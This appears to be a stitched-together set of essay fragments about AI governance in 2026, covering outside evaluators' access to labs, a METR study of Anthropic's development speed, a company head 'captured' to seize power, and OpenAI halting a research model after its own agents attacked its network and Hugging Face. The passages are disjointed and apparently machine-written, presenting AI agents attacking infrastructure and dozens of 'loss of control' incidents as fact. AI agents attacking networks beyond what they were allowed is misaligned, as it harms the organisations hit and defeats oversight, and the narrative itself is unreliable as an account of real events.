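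Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Employees with that fear would be less likely to tell an outsider that someone had captured their company.

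Altman could match Amodei's promise immediately because making a promise required little of him. Anthropic then could not make him keep it in full. OpenAI's critics complained, but the company still decided whom to let in and what to show them.

Even limited access can give rivals information they could not get by themselves. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, in a project that began before the September promises. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reported that Anthropic had trained several models it had not released. Competitors who test only public models would miss both findings. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

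If a captured company head threw out permanent evaluators, that would warn her rivals, just as switching off hardware verification would, but nobody would learn anything from a four-month pilot ending on schedule.

### Agreeing to slow down and forcing a rival to

METR's study does not show that Anthropic slowed down, nor does it prove that Amodei ignored his own advice, since most of the year it measured came before his appeal. But Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in September or October, and METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further progress. In informal polls, employees who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-reports are unreliable, but they give a competitor little reason to expect that Anthropic will fall behind if nobody else slows down.

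On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model behind the attack and of models derived from it. It also delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI had reasons to do this whatever its competitors did, because its own agents had attacked its network, but a controller who had ordered the attack would not have those reasons.

A general slowdown is harder, because each company would rather let the others go first. The same free-riding weakens a coalition against the company head. Evaluators could help companies check that their competitors are complying. But someone who wants to seize power would not keep to a voluntary agreement, and the promises of 2026 gave the companies no power to stop one another. The White House accord also left out foreign developers such as Z.ai.

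Governments did have some power to compel the AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of them. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI will have to answer in court. The federal government had more power than California but preferred to leave the companies in charge, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". Investigations and lawsuits can also take years, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed less than five days.
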